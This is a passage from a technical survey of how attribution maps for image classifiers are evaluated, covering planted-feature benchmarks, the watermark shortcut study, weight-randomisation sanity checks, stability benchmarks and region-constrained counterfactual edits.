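Computer-generated scenes look less artificial than coloured patches and still come with exact outlines of every object. In *CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) used scenes of simple solids and questions such as what colour a particular sphere is. They compared ten attribution methods by how much of the attribution fell on the objects relevant to the question. Because they determined the relevant objects from the question, their test shares the weakness that Zhang and colleagues demonstrated. A trained network can reach the right answer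 without using exactly those objects.

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) get around this by measuring what the network uses. They generated cartoon-like birds of 50 species that differ in five parts, such as the beak and the wings. The software can re-render any bird without one of its parts, leaving no hole in the picture. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the altered images are in-distribution. The drop in score when a part is removed shows how much the network depended on it, and the researchers compare this drop with the part's attribution. They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Of the designs, this one is closest to the question an image editor faces, but the result still depends on what takes the part's place, as in the two-region husky example.

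A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a network so that a small pattern, called a trigger, makes it output a class of the attacker's choice. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) used triggers to test seven attribution methods, treating the trigger as the region each method should highlight. They trained 36 networks with triggers that varied in colour, shape, texture, location and size. Six of the seven methods failed to highlight the entire trigger. However, a map that marks only half the trigger could still be faithful if that half is enough to activate the rule.

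### The watermark experiment of 2026

All these tests check whether a map highlights a region that matters, so a method gets credit even if it would have highlighted that region when it didn't matter. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, checked for this by comparing networks that had different reasons to use the same mark.

Their study was prompted by a well-known result from 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that LRP had highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in the horse class, so the map seemed to have exposed a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere.

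Clark and colleagues made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a pale, translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had the watermark, so it gave no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks. They trained a small convolutional network 25 times on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starting points.

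The networks trained on confounded images learned the shortcut. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a network ranks a random dog and cat correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
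| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Clark and colleagues then computed maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image, so 1 means nothing special and 2 means twice the average. They applied the same measure to two "maps" that ignore the network, namely the image's own pixel values and the output of a Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours. These are the results for cats with the watermark:

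| Method | Confounded network | Balanced network | Network that never saw the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Pixel values | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Every method highlighted the watermark for every network, and most strongly for networks that could not have learned the shortcut. Without the watermark, the measure was close to 1. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied. Across the three versions, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the measure, depending on the method, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced version explained 2% to 3%.

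The 2% to 3% figure understates the difference between the networks because it pools images with and without the watermark, and maps of images without it should differ little between networks. The reported averages and standard errors imply that, among watermarked images alone, the training version explains roughly a tenth of the variation for integrated gradients and a fifth for LRP with the αβ rule.

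Clark and colleagues conclude that a feature's visual prominence drives attribution, largely regardless of what the network learned. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because a feature can influence a network without carrying any information about the label. Suppose one pixel equals the evidence for "dog" plus glare, and a second contains only the glare. A good network subtracts the second from the first. A faithful map must mark the second pixel because the network uses it, even though that pixel carries no information about dogs. A balanced network might similarly use the watermark to correct for the brightening it causes in the photograph.

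The watermark also affected the networks trained without it. Their performance fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the test images carried a watermark, and to 0.847 when most of the dog images did. Some of the attribution given to the watermark was therefore probably faithful.

The results still weaken the case for using attribution to detect shortcuts, because a user normally has one network and no control to compare it with. An attribution of 1.89 looks much like one of 1.72, and the edge filter gives 1.79 without using a network.

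### Reversing the colour scale

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with 0 standing for white and 1 for black. The photographs looked the same, their edges were just as sharp and the networks classified equally well. But under Gradient SHAP and LRP with the ε rule, the watermark now lowered the attribution of its area instead of raising it. The same happened under integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. Under deconvolution and LRP with the αβ rule, the watermark still raised the attribution of its area.

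The formulas explain much of this reversal. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply gradients by the input's distance from a baseline of zero, and LRP's ε rule behaves much like gradient times input. A pale watermark is far from zero on the normal scale but close to zero on the reversed one. The black feathers had the same problem, and a different baseline would change the result. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the input, so reversing the scale affects it less.

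In a second study, Clark and colleagues manipulated the lightness of entire pictures. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and separated hue, lightness and saturation into different channels. In the confounded version, they darkened half the animal photographs and lightened half the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on this version scored 0.968 on similar images but 0.643 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Four of the five methods attributed more to the lightness channel in brighter images and less in darker ones, whichever version the network had trained on. The fifth, deconvolution, attributed more to lightness in both darkened and lightened images, but only for networks trained on the confounded version, which is what a detector of this shortcut should do.

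The two studies used small networks with three convolutional layers and left the methods at their default settings. They did not test Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or vision transformers, so the results may not apply to them.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In most of these tests, the researchers know where to look. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can check without a map by comparing the model's scores with and without the watermark. Maps would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

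Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a classifier on images of dogs and birds in which the background predicted the class. The attribution methods they tested could reveal the classifier's reliance on the background. But participants in a human study failed to identify defective models from the attribution maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions. Zhou and colleagues later found that a network trained on the same data reached high accuracy with the foreground alone, the background alone or both, so a correct map would not necessarily focus on the background.

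In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim (2022) built models that verifiably relied on a planted signal. They then tested whether someone unaware of the signal could discover it from the explanations. The methods were ineffective, especially for signals without a visible outline, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also indicated dependence on a signal in models that did not use it. Clark and colleagues later saw much the same pattern, with watermarks standing out in the maps of networks that had not learned the shortcut.

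If a model relies on a blurred background, even a perfect map with one number per pixel can only mark the background. The user still has to work out whether the background's colour, content or blur mattered.

### Scoring maps against human annotations

Many benchmarks use outlines drawn by people instead of a planted answer. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the outline. Another common measure, intersection over union, turns the map into a mask with a threshold, then divides the area the mask and the outline share by the area they cover together.

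*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied both measures to six attribution methods on eight datasets, from pets to tumours. The two measures can rank the same methods in opposite order. For a ResNet-18 that classified people in photographs as men or women, integrated gradients had an overlap of 0.344 and Grad-CAM 0.130, but Grad-CAM scored higher on the pointing game, at 0.308 to 0.214. The paper's text also describes Grad-CAM as performing better on lung nodules and pancreatic tumours, although its reported overlap was the lowest of the six methods on both.

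The pointing game also favours coarse maps. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates its values by sampling, can give every pixel in a segment of the image the same value, so hundreds or thousands of pixels may tie for the highest value. A widely used software package counts a hit if any of them lies inside the outline. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead picked one of the tied pixels at random, which removed most of both methods' advantage. Averaging every map over 16-by-16-pixel squares brought the leading methods' scores closer together. After this averaging, two versions of LRP led on a vision transformer, while Grad-CAM, the related method LayerCAM and a version of LRP led on ResNet-50.

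Even with fairer scoring, these tests measure plausibility, which is how well a map matches a human explanation. Three of the datasets in *Saliency-Bench* use the outline of the entire foreground object in place of a human explanation. A network that distinguishes 37 breeds of cat and dog may need only the ears, and a map that correctly marked the ears would overlap poorly with the outline of the animal. The outline can test faithfulness only if the researcher has shown that the network uses the whole object and nothing else.

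*Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,528 integrated gradients maps from three networks with boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. Even when the prediction was correct, no network's maps placed more than 15.3% of their attribution inside the boxes on average. The networks might have used other parts of the X-rays, or the maps might have been wrong, and the overlap alone doesn't show which.

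Good overlap was also an unreliable sign of a correct diagnosis. When a network reported the wrong disease, its map still concentrated on real abnormalities more than chance would predict. For one network, a vision transformer, the map covered the relevant area in 51.4% of missed findings, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. Such maps may be faithful, since a network can use the right region and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Zain and colleagues warn hospitals against treating the overlap as evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

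### Whether planted features resemble natural ones

A common objection to planted features is that they are easier to find than natural ones. Watermarks and triggers often have sharp edges and unusual colours, and the edge filter in the 2026 study shows how well a method can do by responding to edges alone. Clark and colleagues make the same point about artificial lesions in medical images, and call for benchmarks whose informative features blend into their surroundings. So a good score on a conspicuous mark is weak evidence that a method would find a subtle natural feature.

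A method that fails in a simple, controlled setting may still work on real photographs. Researchers often assume that it won't, as *AttributionLab* does, but that paper's network is harder for some methods than a trained one would be. Changing a pixel's red value from 255 to 254 switches the network's colour detector off completely, and few image classifiers are likely to be so sensitive to one shade. Failures on this network refute the claim that a method works for every network, and they can expose specific causes of failure, such as a poor baseline, but they don't show how often the method fails on ordinary classifiers.

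Tests with planted features also tend to leave out redundant evidence. When the labels are random, the planted mark is the only useful evidence, so the test cannot show how a method handles a husky that the network could recognise by either its face or its coat. Zhou and colleagues' experiments with higher values of r come closer to this case, but the correct attribution is then a range instead of a single value.

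Zhou and colleagues recommend that before examining the real model, developers train a similar one that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. They also suggest using inpainting to plant more realistic features. The 2026 results are a reason to add a control network for which the same feature is uninformative. If the two networks' attribution maps look alike, developers cannot use the method to determine whether their own model has learned the shortcut.

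## Tests that alter the weights or perturb the image

The simplest control network is one with random weights. It has the same layers as the trained network but has learned nothing, so a map that reflects what the trained network learned should change when the software computes it for the random one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built three tests on this idea:

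- Cascading randomisation gives the last layer random weights, then the last two layers, and so on down to the first. After each step, the software recomputes the map and compares it with the original.
- Single-layer randomisation resets one layer and leaves the others as trained.
- Label randomisation trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them. On new images, this network does no better than chance.

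They used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights they reset in 17 steps, and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps using rank correlation, with and without the signs of their values, and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches. SSIM is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

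| Method | After resetting weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, the object's outline stays | Signs change, the object's outline stays |

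The outline stays in the last row because both methods multiply by the pixel values. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, and two unrelated networks have normally distributed random gradients. The two maps then have a correlation of 0 with signs kept and about 0.58 with absolute values, because both maps are 0 in the same places. Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients therefore passes the test if one keeps the signs. This is a fair defence of the method, but many users look at absolute values, and they would see the same outline of the bird even if the network were untrained.

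Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues report that it does, but its SSIM on Inception stayed about as high as that of guided backpropagation.

Some of the resemblance between maps comes from the architecture. In a network with one convolutional layer of 3 by 3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there. It changes at an edge because different units become active. The map therefore shows edges even when the network is untrained.

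### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass. A small example shows why this recovers the picture. A patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and the network has four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond to the patch. The network has two copies of each filter, one with weight 1 for "husky" and the other with weight −1. The husky logit is therefore 0 for every possible patch, so neither pixel affects it.

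- The gradient adds up the filters that responded, times their class weights. The copies cancel, which gives (0, 0).
- Guided backpropagation drops the copies with negative weights. That leaves (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch itself at double strength.
- Deconvolution also drops those copies, but it keeps the filters that did not respond. The four remaining filters add up to (0, 0).

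Swapping the class weights to get a shih-tzu logit doesn't change the guided backpropagation map.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a network with one layer of many random filters, guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input regardless of class, while the gradient and deconvolution give random noise. Adding max-pooling makes deconvolution behave like guided backpropagation, because max-pooling usually selects the units that responded. The recovery works well because convolutional filters are small. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour channels, on the order of 1,000 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

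The proof assumes random weights, so it doesn't directly apply to trained networks. But Nie and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a trained VGG-16. For a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for every logit they tried, whereas the gradient changed greatly.

### How positive-only rules lose the last layers

Some versions of LRP fail for another reason. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested eight methods that modify the backward pass and found that all except DeepLIFT largely ignored the weights of later layers. One widely used LRP rule passes down only positive relevance, in shares that add up to 1. Sixt and colleagues proved that repeating this kind of step makes the result depend less and less on where the relevance started.

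Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. For "husky" all the relevance starts on the left, and for "shih-tzu" it all starts on the right. After one layer, the left unit has 60% of the relevance for "husky" and 40% for "shih-tzu". After three layers, it has 50.4% and 49.6%, and the maps for the two breeds are practically the same. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" almost identical under this rule. Convolutions slow the effect because each one mixes only nearby locations.

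Negative relevance can prevent this. If the shares were 150% and −50%, the gap between the two classes would double with each layer instead of shrinking. LRP rules with large enough negative shares did stay sensitive to the later layers, but their maps were noisy, and the most common rule with negative shares was still insensitive to those layers. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. The basic LRP rule is also unaffected, since it is equivalent to gradient times input, so only particular LRP rules fail the sanity checks.

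*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favourably, as showing the information in the image that the network used rather than a score for each input. It points out that modified backward passes have helped to detect spurious correlations. However, if a map is the same for every class, a user cannot use it to determine which class a region supports. Sarpong and Commey still give guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails the sanity checks.

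### The effect of the task

A map can also stay the same because it was correct both before and after the weights were randomized. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the digit is the only object in an MNIST image. The correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and the correct map for a random network may well mark it too. If it does, the match is not evidence against the method.

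They designed tasks in which a trained and a random network should give different maps:

- In one task, half the digits lose their bottom half, and the network has to recognise which ones.
- In another, some digits share the image with a rectangle or a circle. One network names the shape and another names the digit.
- In the last, two small photographs appear side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label.

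Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. In the pair of photographs, they marked only the espresso for a network trained on the task, but both photographs for a random network.

This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether, but it doesn't show that the method explains a choice between classes. Yona and Greenfeld judged only a few maps, and did so by eye. A network trained on these tasks may also suppress the irrelevant object in its lower layers, in which case a method that only redraws what passes through those layers would still mark the right object. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that their revised test may be too weak to separate methods.

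In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to three object detectors and concluded that the outcome depended more on the network than on the attribution method. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0, but only because that network has no ReLUs, which reduces the method to the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, SSIM stayed high partly because random weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps. The study is small, with 15 detections scored by eye.

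### Why noisy maps do well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, made the most detailed case against ranking methods by these tests. All of them except Weber had also co-written the paper that introduced LRP. Their first objection concerns SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

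where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is about 0 and so is SSIM. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. The plain gradient is noisy, so part of its success may come from the noise.

They also show that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, for three reasons:

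1. If the lower layers don't respond to a region, such as the smooth surface of a lake, no choice of upper layers can make the score depend on it. A faithful map gives the lake nothing before and after.
2. Strong activations tend to dominate whatever random weights come next. Suppose one activation is ten times as large as another, and each gets a random weight from the same normal distribution centred on zero. If the stronger one contributes positively, the weaker one has only about a 3% chance of contributing at least as much.
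3. Skip connections carry signals around a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its logits still correlated strongly with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed. The map was right not to change much, because the network hadn't.

They started from a conflict between tests. Guided backpropagation does badly under randomisation, but when they replaced the most important patches of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, it and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients. The patch result is weaker evidence than their mathematics, because removal tests have their own biases. In the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, integrated gradients ranked ahead of guided backpropagation in all five removal tests compared earlier.

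Binder and colleagues don't dispute that maps should depend on the weights. They recommend using the tests only to check whether randomising the weights changes the maps, not to rank the methods that pass.

### What users can conclude from a pass or a failure

Failing a weight-randomisation test is informative if randomisation really changed the network's output, the comparison kept the signs of the attributions, and the correct region differed before and after. The map then doesn't reflect what the randomised layers contributed. This rules out guided backpropagation for explaining why an ordinary classifier labelled an image husky rather than shih-tzu, because the last layer determines the label.

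A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights somehow, and a simple filter can be enough to pass. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) compute gradient times input for every class and keep a pixel only if the chosen class gives it the highest positive or the lowest negative value of all classes. With 1,000 classes and random gradients, this keeps only about 2 pixels in 1,000, so the map goes almost blank and the method passes. The filter may be useful, since it removes pixels that support every class alike, but the blank map for a random network is no evidence that the map for the trained one is correct.

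A trained network is also easy to tell apart from one with random weights. Users usually need to distinguish between two trained networks, one that relies on a shortcut and one that doesn't, and several methods barely did so in the watermark experiment of 2026.

### Shifting every image by the same amount

The remaining tests change the image while keeping the network's prediction fixed. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) shifted the input data by a constant in a way that does not affect the model. They argue that a map should change only as much as the model is sensitive to the transformation, a requirement they call input invariance, and that many methods violate it.

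For example, suppose a model gives a one-pixel image the score 3x, where x is the pixel's value. If x is 0.2, the score is 0.6. If we add 1 to every image and subtract 3 from the score to compensate, the pixel becomes 1.2 and the score is still 0.6. The gradient is 3 in both cases, but gradient times input rises from 0.6 to 3.6, as does integrated gradients with a baseline of 0.

The shift only has to be the same for every image. It can differ from pixel to pixel, so it can be a picture, and an outline of that picture may then appear in the map.

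After the shift, a baseline of 0 represents an image darker than black, and 3.6 is the correct difference from that image, so it is a slight overstatement to call the new integrated gradients map incorrect. If the user shifts the baseline too, the attribution returns to 0.6. The test counts most against gradient times input, which has the same weakness but no baseline that a user can adjust.

### Small perturbations that redraw the map

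Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 that an attacker can drastically alter an attribution map by changing the image in ways people cannot see. In *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues describe the general method, in which the attacker searches for an image that is numerically close to the original and gets the same predicted class but very different attributions. Researchers often measure the change by how many top-ranked pixels the two maps share, or by the maps' rank correlation.

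Also in 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues traced this weakness to the curvature of the network's output, meaning how fast the gradient changes from one image to the next. For a small change δ in the image,

∇F(x + δ) − ∇F(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If H is large in some direction, a tiny step in that direction changes the gradient map a great deal while the score hardly moves. In the earlier example x + 0.01 sin(1000x), moving x by about 0.003 is enough to take the gradient from one extreme to the other.

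Their remedy is to smooth the network before computing the map, by replacing each ReLU with the softplus function

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

A smaller β makes the bend at zero more gradual. When z goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with β = 10 rises only from 0.475 to 0.525. As with SmoothGrad, a map computed with softplus describes a smoothed model rather than the one in use.

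A developer can also train a model so that its maps mislead people while its predictions stay nearly the same.

### A stability benchmark from 2026

Most changes to a photograph are not attacks. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested how maps respond to ordinary ones:

- a rotation by 15 degrees
- a sideways shift of 20 pixels
- a 50% increase in brightness
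- random noise
- strong JPEG compression

They compared maps only when the network's top class stayed the same, because a different prediction may deserve a different explanation.

The suite covers four methods, four networks and three image collections. Its composite score averages SSIM, the overlap between the 100 highest values in each map, and a rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the three components for ImageNet, with the rank correlation converted back to its usual scale, and the composite for all three collections.

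| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | Composite, ImageNet | Composite, CIFAR-10 | Composite, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

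The rescaling makes the noisier methods look more stable than they are, because two unrelated maps score 0.5. Integrated gradients has a rescaled value of 0.603, which corresponds to a weak correlation of 0.21. Only about 11 of the 100 highest values in its map were still in the top 100 after the change.

Grad-CAM ranked first in all 12 combinations of network and image collection, and the choice of method mattered more than the choice of network. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM did well because small changes have little effect on its coarse 7 by 7 grid. They are probably right, but that means a method can score higher partly because its resolution is low.

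Rotation makes this bias worse. The suite compares the two maps pixel by pixel without rotating the second one back. A 15-degree rotation moves a point 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels, so even a perfectly faithful map that follows the dog to its new position scores lower. Grad-CAM's grid cells are 32 pixels wide, which hides much of this movement. The comparison method therefore accounts for part of the finding that geometric changes disturb maps more than changes in brightness and noise do (a composite of 0.497 against 0.557).

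The filter discarded most of the data. On average, 34.5% of images kept their class under noise and 30.9% under rotation, but only 1.0% under compression, 0.8% under brightening and 0.1% under the sideways shift. Those last figures are suspiciously low, since ImageNet classifiers usually tolerate a shift of 20 pixels.

The reported shares also contradict each other. The average for ImageNet is 63.3%, but the highest values for the five changes average only about 41%. The smallest group of retained images reportedly contains 553 images, yet the shift never retained more than 0.6% of a collection, or 240 images. For COCO, the study gave each network a new last layer for 80 classes and did no fine-tuning, so the predictions presumably came from an untrained layer.

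These problems make the exact scores unreliable. The methods' ranking is more believable because it was the same on all three collections. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress that the ranking measures stability, not faithfulness, since a method that always returned the same wrong map would score highly.

### Unstable maps or unstable networks

An unstable map can also be an accurate description of an unstable network. Kiourti and colleagues argue that the usual tests confuse instability in the map with instability in the network, because they treat images as similar if they look similar to people or have similar pixel values. In one of their examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel led the network to misclassify about half the copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 raised the share to 85%. When the network responds so differently to these images, accurate maps for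 them may have to differ too.

They therefore call two images similar only if their pixels are close and the logit of the predicted class differs by at most a set amount. To find such images, they train a small image generator for each photograph. Their stability score is the average distance between the attribution map of the original and the maps of the generated images.

To test the idea, they trained an accurate and an inaccurate network on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. An older measure of stability ranked integrated gradients last for the accurate network but fourth for the inaccurate one. The new score put the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset.

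Kiourti and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the score measures the method and not the network. But it could also arise because their score doesn't adjust for the size of the attributions, so a method that returns small values scores well on any network. Their examples also allow the logit to differ by up to 5, which can change the odds of a class by a factor of almost 150.

Even when two images produce exactly the same logits, their correct maps can differ, because the network can reach the same output from different evidence. In the two-region husky example, an image with only the face and an image with only the coat both score 1, but their correct maps don't overlap. Holding the prediction or the score constant therefore removes only one good reason for a map to change.

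A more stable method can even be less faithful. Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, the correlation between the total attribution of a random set of pixels and the drop in the logit when a baseline replaces those pixels. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable and had higher fidelity. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SmoothGrad, because this measure favors methods that estimate contributions relative to a baseline, which SmoothGrad doesn't do.

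## Choosing where to edit from an attribution map

Users can also judge an attribution map by how well it helps with practical tasks, such as choosing where to edit an image so that the classifier assigns it to a chosen target class. The edited image is called a counterfactual. It must look realistic, which distinguishes it from an adversarial image, where changes too small to see flip the classifier's decision. The two are closely related because programs often make both by following the classifier's gradient towards the target class.

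### Why an unrestricted edit leaves its cause unclear

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, start from a photograph that a classifier correctly labels as a jay. They use a leading method of the time to edit the photograph so that the classifier labels it as a bulbul, another bird. The edited image looks realistic and stays close to the original, but the method has changed the bird's head, its feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Any of these changes, or several together, could have changed the label.

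Undoing the changes one at a time and rerunning the classifier can miss changes that matter. If the new head and the new feathers are each enough for "bulbul", undoing either one leaves the label unchanged, as with the husky's face and coat. Testing every combination would avoid this, but four changes have 16 combinations, and few edits can be split into such distinct parts.

The remedy that Sobieski and colleagues propose is to fix an edit region in advance. If x* is the original image, y the target class and R a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, the edited image x must satisfy

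argmax_k f(k | x) = y and (1 − R) ⊙ x = (1 − R) ⊙ x*

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first condition requires the target class, and the second requires every pixel outside the region to stay as it was. For the jay, editing the head alone produced "bulbul", and so did editing the body alone.

Since the classifier is a fixed function of the pixels, a change inside the edited region must have flipped the decision. This narrows down the cause but doesn't isolate it, because the colour, texture and shape of the head can all change at once. In a small follow-up study, 13 of 15 participants with a background in machine learning found edits restricted to a region more useful than unrestricted ones for understanding the classifier.

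The region can come from a user with a brush tool, from a program that outlines objects, or from an attribution map.

### SCOUT: combining the maps of two classes

Editing a husky into a shih-tzu calls for a contrastive map. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, combined maps to find regions that count for one class and not for another. At each location, SCOUT multiplies three values:

d = a_predicted × (max a_rival − a_rival) × a_confidence

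SCOUT uses three maps, each computed with the same formula as HiResCAM. The first is the attribution for the predicted class. The second is large where the rival class has little attribution. The third is the attribution for the classifier's confidence, for example its highest class probability, and it sharpens the result when the first two maps both cover most of the animal.

With made-up values for a husky photograph, the calculation looks like this:

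| | Face | Coat | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for "husky" | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Map for "shih-tzu" | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum of the shih-tzu map minus its value | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Map for confidence | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 48 | 5 |

SCOUT picks the coat, which is sensible because the face supports both breeds equally. But the region where the rival's value is highest always gets 0, however strongly it supports the predicted class. If the husky map gave the face 50 instead of 5, the product would still be 0, whereas subtracting one map from the other would give 45.

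Wang and Vasconcelos tested SCOUT on photographs of 200 bird species in which people had marked body parts and described their attributes. To measure plausibility, they counted a part as a right answer if its attributes differed strongly between the two species being compared. SCOUT's combined maps found such parts better than single-class maps did, and the gain was larger when a weaker network had confused the two species.

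They also used the maps to teach people to distinguish two warblers. Before training, every learner answered "don't know" to every question. After seeing ten pairs of photographs with the SCOUT regions highlighted, learners got 95% right, compared with 60% for those shown random regions and 77% for those shown whole photographs. The random-region group makes this a well-designed experiment, because it shows that the choice of region mattered and not just the practice. But the experiment measures what people can learn from a region, which may differ from what the network uses.

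SCOUT highlights a region in the input photograph and a matching region in a real photograph of the rival class. It does not edit either photograph, so its results don't show whether changing the first region would change the model's decision.

### From an attribution map to an edit region

Sobieski and colleagues do make the edit. Their method is called RCSB, for region-constrained counterfactual Schrödinger bridge, and its default way of choosing a region has three steps:

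1. Compute the integrated gradients map for the class that the classifier predicts.
2. Divide the image into square cells of c by c pixels, and add up the absolute attributions in each cell.
3. Keep the cells with the highest sums until they cover a fraction a of the image.

An image of 256 by 256 pixels with c = 16 has 16 rows of 16 cells, or 256 cells of 256 pixels each. With a = 0.05, the region should contain 12.8 cells. Twelve cells cover 4.7% of the image and thirteen cover 5.1%.

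The cells matter because integrated gradients scatters its highest values across the image. In a photograph of a squirrel, the top 5% of single pixels were spread across the picture, while the top 5% of 16-pixel cells covered only the squirrel's head. Smaller cells allow more scatter. With c = 4, which Sobieski and colleagues used in their main experiments, the same image has 4,096 cells, and a = 0.2 selects about 819 of them.

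Unlike XRAI, RCSB ignores the signs of the attributions when it adds them up. Noise therefore can't cancel within a cell, so a noisy patch of background ranks higher than it would with XRAI.

### Filling the region

RCSB fills the region with an inpainting model called I²SB, which learned to complete ImageNet photographs with missing parts. The program first mixes noise into the region. A setting τ controls how much, and with τ = 0.6 each pixel in the region starts as 40% original and 60% noise. A lower τ preserves more of the original content. The program then takes 100 steps, each of which works as follows:

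1. The inpainting model predicts the finished image from the current, noisy one.
2. The classifier scores that prediction, and the program computes the gradient of the log-probability of the target class with respect to the current image.
3. The program smooths this gradient over successive steps and divides it by the size of the first one.
4. It moves the image along the gradient, multiplied by a guidance scale s, and towards the predicted finished image.

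The prediction in the first step means the classifier doesn't have to score noisy images. Classifiers aren't trained on such images, so their gradients on them are unreliable. When Sobieski and colleagues fed the noisy images to the classifier directly, the fills looked unrealistic and barely reflected the target class.

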